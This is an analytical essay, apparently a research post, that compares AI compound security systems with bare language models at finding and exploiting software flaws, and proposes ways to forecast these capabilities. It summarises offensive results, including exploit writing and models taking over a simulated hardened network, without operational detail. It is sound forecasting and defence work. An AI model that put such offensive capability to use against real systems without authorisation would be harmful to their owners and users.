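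Code-Augur is designed to catch flaws that an agent has wrongly dismissed. When its agent decides that a piece of code is safe, it must write the assumption behind that decision into the program as an assertion. A fuzzer then tries to break the assertion. If it succeeds, either the program has a flaw or the agent has misunderstood the code and must revise the assumption.

For example, Little CMS, a colour-management library, checks that an image's pixel format matches its colour space, but one special format passes automatically. A malicious file can therefore declare 13 colour channels where the colour space has one, and the program later reads past a 4-byte buffer. An assertion that the two channel counts are equal fails as soon as they differ, long before any memory error, which gives the fuzzer a much easier target than the crash.

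The researchers tested the systems on 39 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge and 24 recently disclosed flaws from OSV, a public database. They counted the known flaws each system reproduced and any additional ones it found.

| Flaws found | Code-Augur | Claude Code | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest code, known, Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 39 | 32 of 39 | 25 of 39 |
| Contest code, additional, Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 12 | 11 |
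| Contest code, known, DeepSeek | 29 of 39 | 29 of 39 | 21 of 39 |
| Contest code, additional, DeepSeek | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| OSV, known, Sonnet 4.6 | 8 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 9 of 22 |
| OSV, additional, Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 26 | 20 |
| Average cost per run, Sonnet 4.6 | $45 | $16 | $74 |

Code-Augur did no better overall on known flaws than a plain coding agent, and the plain agent beat the contest winner on the contest's own code. This is probably the clearest evidence that newer models can do work that once needed a large system. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain the result, because the organisers published most of this contest code in May 2026, after both models had finished training.

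But the comparison puts Atlantis at a disadvantage. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *OSS-CRS* that the original system needs more than 20 cloud machines, so 12 cores for four hours is a small fraction of what it was designed to use. Four of the seven flaws separating Atlantis from Claude Code were in shadowsocks, where some contest systems had treated five overflows in one function as a single flaw. Some of the gap may therefore come from how Atlantis groups crashes.

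Code-Augur's advantage is in the additional flaws. On the contest code, it found about twice as many as Claude Code when both used Sonnet 4.6 and three times as many when both used DeepSeek. When the results from both models are combined, Code-Augur found additional flaws in 16 of 23 groups of challenges, compared with 9 for Claude Code.

The OSV result is much less convincing. Of Code-Augur's 50 additional flaws, 37 came from four versions of one program, the satellite-navigation service gpsd, and some of those may be the same flaw in more than one version. Without gpsd, Code-Augur found 13 and Claude Code found 26. But 24 of Claude Code's 26 came from assimp, a library for 3D models, so a single program could have reversed the result in either direction.

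Claude Code also spent less, using only $16 of its $100 on average, presumably because it treated the task as finished. Across both benchmarks, Code-Augur with Sonnet 4.6 found 46% more flaws for 2.8 times the money, so each flaw cost almost twice as much. Running Claude Code three times might have closed much of the gap, or it might have produced the same flaws again. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, and they seem to have run each system only once with Sonnet 4.6.

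Code-Augur's results with DeepSeek, the cheaper model, give Fort's position some support. This combination found more flaws in total than Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks and cost less, averaging $2.19 per run, so a better system made up for a weaker model. But Sonnet 4.6 was not the strongest model available, and the system's advantage might be smaller over a model that wrongly dismisses fewer flaws.

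Luo and colleagues could make this comparison because Chin and colleagues had built OSS-CRS, which runs different systems on the same projects with the same kind of limits on processors, memory and model fees. Chin and colleagues point out that the AI Cyber Challenge scored whole systems, so its results couldn't be credited to any one technique. They also adapted Atlantis to run in OSS-CRS and used it on eight real projects, where it found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them severe. That is decent evidence that Atlantis's methods work outside the contest. To learn how much the system contributed, someone would have to compare these finds with a plain agent's on the same eight projects.

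### Choosing where to look

A system probably still helps most in choosing which code to examine, though the system can be very simple. Semgrep's models did far better once somebody had picked the function, and nano-analyzer got useful results from a weak model just by running it on every file.

*Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes a more selective system, AFuzz, which starts from known bugs and sends agents to look for similar ones. It records what the agents have investigated so they don't repeat work. AFuzz found 40 bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, three of them duplicates, and earned $35,000 in bounties. It also used V8's old bugs to find 14 bugs in Safari's engine and five in Firefox's. Park and Yun list cost and the need for known bugs as unsolved problems.

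Big Sleep's engineers supplied the same strategy in 2024, and by 2026 Opus 4.6 had thought of it unprompted while searching Ghostscript. Models can therefore devise good search strategies themselves, but they still benefit from software that applies a strategy thoroughly, since an agent may stop after its first few ideas. Even Anthropic relied on a file ranking, and it doesn't appear to have published a run of Mythos Preview on the same program without one, so the value of the ranking for a strong model is unknown.

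### Spotting the flaw

As models have grown stronger, recognising a flaw has come to depend mostly on the model rather than the system around it. The near tie between Code-Augur and Claude Code on known flaws suggests this, as does XBOW's steady improvement with new models. Of the 117 flaws Code-Augur found with Sonnet 4.6, 54 came directly from reading the code, 45 from broken assertions and 18 from ordinary fuzzing. Broken assertions are where a system may still help, although the agent might have found some of those 45 flaws by reading for longer.

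Other results are harder to attribute to the system or the model. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *FuzzingBrain V2* that a new version of one contest system found 36 of the 40 flaws in C programs from the final, whereas fuzzing alone had found 30. But they both redesigned the system and switched to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, so either change could explain the result. The paper also gives inconsistent counts of the previously unknown flaws found in real software, with 29 in the abstract and 41 in the introduction.

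Finding some kinds of flaw may still require specialised tools. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* tested for a web flaw that lets a user open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. Among the 17 set-ups without a custom scaffold, Mythos Preview ranked 15th by the share of flaws found, and Semgrep reports a large gap between these set-ups and those with custom scaffolds. This is weak evidence because one of the custom scaffolds was Semgrep's own product, Mythos Preview ran in a tool configured to look for many kinds of flaw, and Semgrep scored it by a different method from the rest.

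### Proving it

Proving a flaw involves producing an input that triggers it and deciding whether the result matters. General agents have become good at producing inputs. In Luo and colleagues' test, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 32 contest flaws and had to supply a working proof for each. But it started with a fuzz target and a program ready to run, so somebody had already done part of the work a system would otherwise do. OSS-Fuzz provides this preparation for many open-source projects, but companies have to do it themselves for their private software.

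Models are less reliable at deciding whether a finding matters. Ziegler found that Mythos Preview rejected false reports better than many earlier models, but sometimes also rejected real flaws because the evidence didn't meet its criteria exactly. It also tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. When judging whether a script was safe to run against a live website, it was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 81.2% for Opus 4.6 and 90.1% for the much smaller Haiku 4.5. XBOW had tuned the prompts for Haiku, so the comparison with Opus is fairer, but it still suggests that being better at finding bugs doesn't automatically make a model better at judging them.

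An independent validator therefore remains useful with strong models, and it costs little compared with the search. Even after a crash under a sanitizer confirms a flaw, people still have to decide what to fix first. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* describes people's capacity to assess, report and patch flaws as the bottleneck, now that finding them has become much easier. None of the comparisons here measures how many false reports a strong model would send without a validator. Luo and colleagues avoided the question by counting only inputs that triggered a flaw through a trusted fuzz target.

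### Exploiting it

The evidence that the model matters more than the system around it is strongest at the exploitation stage. When Anthropic repeated its Firefox experiment with Mythos Preview in place of Opus 4.6, working exploits went from rare to routine, and Mythos Preview gained control of the processor's registers in 29 further attempts. If the experiment was otherwise unchanged, better security tools can't explain most of that difference. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure exploit writing, and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

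AISLE's experiments don't challenge this, because its models only described attacks. Fort expects that access to tools would narrow the gap, and he may be right. On the ExploitBench scoreboard that Anthropic cited, only one model besides Mythos Preview reached the hardest goal, and that model had a proprietary scaffold. This hints that designed tools can help at this stage too. Measuring how much they help would require giving a specialised exploit-writing system and a plain agent the same model, flaws and budget. There seems to be no published test of that kind for memory errors.

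## Should a forecast be about the model or the system?

Compound systems found a previously unknown flaw about seven months before bare models did, and found many such flaws about eight months before. This order is unsurprising because a bare model is itself one of the systems that people can build from it. The best of those systems must therefore be at least as good as the bare model and can't reach a milestone later. A forecaster learns very little from the order and more from the length of the lead.

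This argument applies to the best system people could build, so a particular system can still do worse than a plain agent. For example, Claude Code reproduced more of the AI Cyber Challenge's known flaws than Atlantis did when both used the same model. The argument is also about abilities rather than publication dates, so it is consistent with the fact that no published system wrote memory-error exploits before Claude Opus 4.6 did.

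Forecasters can use the same logic to check their own numbers. For any milestone and date, the probability that some system has reached the milestone must be at least as high as the probability that a bare model has. Someone who gives bare models a 40% chance of reaching a milestone by 2028 and systems a 30% chance has made a mistake, unless their definition of a system excludes bare models.

### From a multiplier to a number of months

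Evaluators often describe a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability. They measure length by the time a human expert would need. Suppose a bare model's horizon doubles every D months, and a system built on the same model can complete tasks k times as long. On the day the system reaches a milestone, the bare model's horizon is 1/k of the length required. It needs log₂(k) more doublings, so:

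lead time = D × log₂(k)

If k is 4 and the milestone is an eight-hour task, the bare model can handle two-hour tasks when the system reaches the milestone. The bare model then needs two more doublings, from two hours to four and from four to eight, which take 2D months.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons on hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the institute's estimates of the doubling time as 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. The later estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, on a trend that starts in late 2024. With k = 4, the lead time is 16 months at the slower rate and 9.4 months at the faster one.

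So the lead can shrink by more than six months even if the system adds as much as before. A shrinking lead is weak evidence that systems have stopped mattering, because faster progress in models would also shrink it.

The formula also works in reverse. A forecaster who has observed a lead can estimate the multiplier as k = 2^(lead ÷ D).

| Lead time | k if D = 8 months | k if D = 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
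| 7 months (one unknown flaw) | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 8 months (many unknown flaws) | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 16 months | 4.0 | 10.6 |

The seven-month lead implies that security tools multiply the length of the tasks a model can do by a factor k of less than 3. OpenAI's first High designation came 16 months after Big Sleep's first SQLite find, but that interval is not a lead time, and treating it as one would put k above 10. With an error margin of six months in either direction, the eight-month lead could be anything from 2 to 14 months, which allows values of k from about 1.2 to 7.9.

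### Assumptions behind the formula

The most important assumption is that k stays constant. The formula depends only on the value of k on the day the system reaches the milestone, but a forecaster who estimates k from one milestone and applies it to the next assumes it hasn't changed. If models learn to do what the rest of the system used to do, k falls towards 1 and the lead towards zero. The near tie between Code-Augur and Claude Code on known flaws suggests that this may already have happened for some tasks.

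D also has to stay constant while the bare model catches up. AISI checked how much its 4.7-month figure depended on any single model and got values from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which would put the lead for k = 4 between 8.2 and 10 months. That range is much narrower than the difference between AISI's two estimates, made three months apart. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they are part of a new, faster trend. It also warns that its curve is not a prediction.

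The method also assumes that task length tracks vulnerability discovery, which is probably its weakest part. In AISI's tasks, a model has to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained set-ups. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Each task has a solution, so it makes sense to ask how long an expert would take, but a search of SQLite may produce nothing. An expert who happened to open the right function might have found the flaw that Big Sleep found in an hour, while others could have spent months reading the rest of the program. It is therefore unclear how long the equivalent task is, or what "k times as long" means.

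There is also no good measurement of k for the systems that found real flaws. XBOW's GPT-5 experiment can't be used to measure k because it changed only the model.

Two studies from the first half of 2025 allow a rough guess. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes a track for AI teams that March at *Cyber Apocalypse*, an annual capture-the-flag contest. Two teams entered four agents, and the best placed in the top 10% of more than 8,000 registered teams. The study estimated the horizon at about one hour for a 50% success rate. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls measuring the best models on five benchmarks that June and finding a 50% horizon of only six minutes that doubled roughly every five months.

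Dividing one horizon by the other gives k = 10 and a lead of almost 17 months. But the tasks were different, and the contest's one-hour figure was the time a median participant needed, which is probably longer than an expert would take. Peters also allowed each model only one attempt. The last two differences both raise the ratio, so the true multiplier was probably well below 10.

### A larger budget can look like a better system

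Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, later applied the time-horizon method to 291 hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. It gave each model two million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) quotes the researchers' 50% horizon estimates of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

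With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose to 10.5 hours, 3.4 times as long as before, even though Lyptus hadn't added any security tools. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, which is longer than either of the leads that compound systems had in finding unknown flaws.

The multiplier may be somewhat too high. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, Lyptus tested the higher limit by re-running the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. This gave the model a second attempt as well as a higher limit, and it might have solved some of those tasks by retrying them under the old limit.

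AISI and Irregular found a similar effect in tests with much higher token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the highest limit cost only around $10. Newer models gained more than older ones from the same increase in budget. AISI couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

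*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on AISI's simulated networks. Their performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power they used, again without a plateau.

Spending more doesn't always improve results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, rose with spending, but the highest-spending runs didn't necessarily do best on BOTS v1, a test of defensive work. The study calculated what completed runs would have scored under a lower budget. Evaluators could use this method to publish results for several budgets without paying for new runs.

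A forecast about "the model" therefore has to specify a token limit. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates their time horizons. It says this limit understates what models can do, but keeps it because without one, models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon.

A result from December 2026 shows how much such a limit could hide. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. The models had only an objective and a machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux with standard security programs. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A forecaster who asked about models limited to 2.5 million tokens would almost certainly have recorded a failure.

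The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the result came from a general model with ordinary tools, and the test was closer to a real attack than most tests of compound systems.

### Three possible forecasting units

A forecaster can choose a model under a fixed scaffold, the best system anyone has made public, or confirmed finds in real software.

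| | Model under a fixed scaffold | Best public system | Confirmed real-world finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to harm | Low, because attackers can use better tools and larger budgets | Higher, because attackers could build something similar | The flaws are real, but defenders usually get them fixed |
| Repeatability | High | Low, because each team uses a different scaffold | Very low, because nobody can discover the same flaw afresh |
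| Ease of resolution | Easy until models solve nearly everything | Judges must decide which systems and results qualify | Judges must wait for maintainers and trust partial records |
| Exposure to private work | Unreleased models | Unreleased models and private systems | Both of these, plus flaws that attackers keep secret |

The best argument for forecasting a model under a fixed scaffold is that evaluators can attribute a change in score to the model. They can also rerun older models to measure a trend. AISI tested models on 70 hacking tasks and found that GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. AISI could not have measured that gap in months if each model had used a different scaffold.

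The main objection to measuring models with a fixed scaffold is that attackers won't use that scaffold. AISI's time-horizon suite is also becoming too easy for the strongest models. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. A scaffold that is fair to one model may also handicap another, as XBOW found when its limit on actions made Claude Opus 4.7 look weak.

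Tracking the best public system is more useful for readers who want to know what attackers or defenders could do now. De Moor and Ziegler make this case in their reply to OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 could not solve its network scenarios unaided. They argue that a platform can supply the aid, so a person doesn't have to. For example, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that ARTEMIS, a scaffold its researchers built and tested on an organisation's live network, compared favourably with human professionals at a fraction of the cost.

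Systems also matter for attackers who can get only downloadable models. Suppose such models are four months behind the leading ones, as GLM-5.2 was, and that k = 4 for both. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a system built on a downloadable model would still reach a milestone about five months before the best bare model. A forecast that covered only leading models with simple tools would miss this earlier date.

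But a trend in the best public system's results combines several changes, since a new record could come from a better model, a larger budget, or the first serious attempt. The last is a problem when few people try. Only two AI teams entered *Cyber Apocalypse*, so the best result there may have been far below what a good team could have achieved. The multiplier is also unknown for ARTEMIS, because the researchers left comparisons of different scaffolds and models for future work.

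Counting confirmed finds avoids the question of whether a benchmark is realistic. If a maintainer fixes a previously unknown flaw that a system or model reported, the find was real. But the number of finds depends heavily on how many people are searching and how much they spend. If a company doubled its budget for scanning open-source software, the count could rise sharply with no improvement in the models. The count also leaves out flaws found by attackers, who don't report them, and a flaw that a defender finds and fixes makes an attack less likely. A forecast of confirmed finds is therefore partly a forecast of company budgets and publication policies.

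On balance, the model under a fixed scaffold is the best basis for a trend, and the best system is usually the better guide to what people need to prepare for. A forecaster can combine them by projecting the date for the bare model and subtracting a range of lead times. Suppose the trend has a bare model reaching some milestone in June 2028. If the multiplier k is between 2 and 8 and D is 4.7 months, the lead is between 4.7 and 14.1 months, so the best system should reach the milestone between about April 2027 and January 2028. The range is wide mostly because so little is known about k. Confirmed finds are most useful as a check, since a real find long before the projected date would show that the trend or the multiplier was too low.

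For decisions about a particular model, such as whether to release it, the fixed test should carry more weight, though evaluators also need to consider what others could build around the model. The developers' capability thresholds don't settle whether a forecast should be about the model or the system, because some of their wording could refer to either.

### Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts

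At least one group of forecasters treated the model and the system separately from the start. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) published separate low-elicitation and high-elicitation forecasts for Cybench and for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software projects.

They first fitted a straight line between the release dates of leading models and the models' Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between pairs of chatbot answers. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between Elo ratings and benchmark scores. They chose this two-step method after testing several on past results from 38 models. Its average error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates. Another method was slightly more accurate but needed scores on several benchmarks,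 which weren't available for all the leading models.

For the low-elicitation forecast, Pimpale and colleagues ran 17 models in one simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor, limiting each run to 50 messages and two million tokens. This setup is close to a bare model in a general agent loop. The high-elicitation forecast added the best results from public leaderboards, where teams had used more elaborate scaffolds. The same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it.

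| Forecast made in February 2025 | Cybench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Score in January 2026, low elicitation | 55% | 54% |
| Score in January 2026, high elicitation | 66% | 87% |
| Date of a 90% score, low elicitation | June 2027 | January 2028 |
| Date of a 90% score, high elicitation | December 2026 | March 2026 |
| Implied lead time | 6 months | 22 months |

The last row follows from the two above it. The leads differ by a factor of almost four, although the researchers used the same method and the same simple scaffold for both benchmarks. They attribute this to other teams having put far less effort into Cybench. If so, lead time partly reflects how hard people have tried, and a short lead on a neglected benchmark doesn't show that better systems would help little there.

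How much it matters whether a forecast tracks the model or the system also depends on how uncertain the forecast already is. For a 90% score on Cybench with high elicitation, the 95% interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029, or 36 months, and switching between model and system would move the date by only 6 months. For SWE-bench Verified, the interval was 23 months and the switch moved the date by 22, so a forecaster who confused the two could make an error nearly as large as the interval.

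Pimpale and colleagues warned that both forecasts might underestimate the pace of progress, because neither accounted for models that improve by using more computing power on each answer. The later results on token budgets suggest the warning was sensible.

Settling the two forecasts also requires different evidence. A high score that a developer gets with its own scaffold is relevant to the high-elicitation forecast. To settle the low-elicitation one, somebody has to keep running new models with the original scaffold and limits. Otherwise a judge may compare a forecast about models with a result from a system and wrongly conclude that progress was faster than expected.

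### One question in two versions

Forecasters say that a question resolves when a judge settles the answer under rules written in advance. The following question could have been asked at the start of 2024:

*By 31 December of a given year, will public evidence show that a language model found at least 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in software that people use?*

In the model version, only a bare model counts. In the system version, any set-up that contains a language model counts, including a bare model. These rules apply:

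1. All 20 finds must come from one named model or one named system.
2. The model must have spotted each flaw or produced the input that triggered it. Writing a fuzz target for a fuzzer isn't enough.
3. People may choose the program, prepare it and check the reports. They may not point to the file or code change that contains the flaw.
4. Owners or maintainers must have accepted at least 20 of the findings by the deadline. A finder's own count is enough only if an owner, a maintainer or a reporting platform has published figures that support it.
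5. In the model version, the model may have a command line and standard programs, including debuggers and fuzzers. It may not have a security workflow that someone designed in advance, such as one that ranks files and assigns them to agents.

| Deadline | System version | Model version |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | No | No |
| End of 2025 | Yes, because of XBOW | Probably no |
| End of 2026 | Yes | Yes, if Claude Opus 4.6's search of Firefox meets rule 5 |

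XBOW met the system version's requirements in June 2025 with 130 resolved reports. HackerOne's total for all autonomous agents supports XBOW's count well enough for a threshold of 20. Google had announced 26 vulnerabilities from model-written fuzz targets in November 2024, but rule 2 excludes them. Without that rule, the system version would have resolved yes seven months earlier.

The model version of the forecast is harder to judge. o3 found a single kernel flaw in May 2025, in code Heelan had chosen. GPT-5 found 22 previously unknown flaws in CyberGym's open search, so maintainers would have had to accept nearly all of them by the end of 2025 for the forecast to come true. Sanitizer crashes alone wouldn't satisfy rule 4.

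The 22 Firefox vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 found in early 2026 would probably be enough. But if that search included the file-ranking step that Anthropic later described for Mythos Preview, a strict judge would have to reject the result, while a lenient one might decide that asking the model to rank files is too small an addition to matter. The question's wording should settle whether that step is allowed before anyone makes a forecast.

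The rules don't limit spending, which is an obvious gap. Adding a limit would have made the past record almost useless, because Anthropic didn't publish the cost of the Opus 4.6 search and XBOW hasn't published its total costs. A new question can require published costs from the start.

A new question also needs a harder milestone, such as taking control of a hardened network while people are defending it, which AISI's December test didn't include. In the model version, the model would get only the objective and a standard Kali Linux machine, while in the system version teams could add any software they liked. Both would have a limit of $500 per run, slightly above the $429 median cost of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on AISI's network. If an independent evaluator ran both versions on the same network, the months between the first success in each would be a lead time that extra spending couldn't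 explain.
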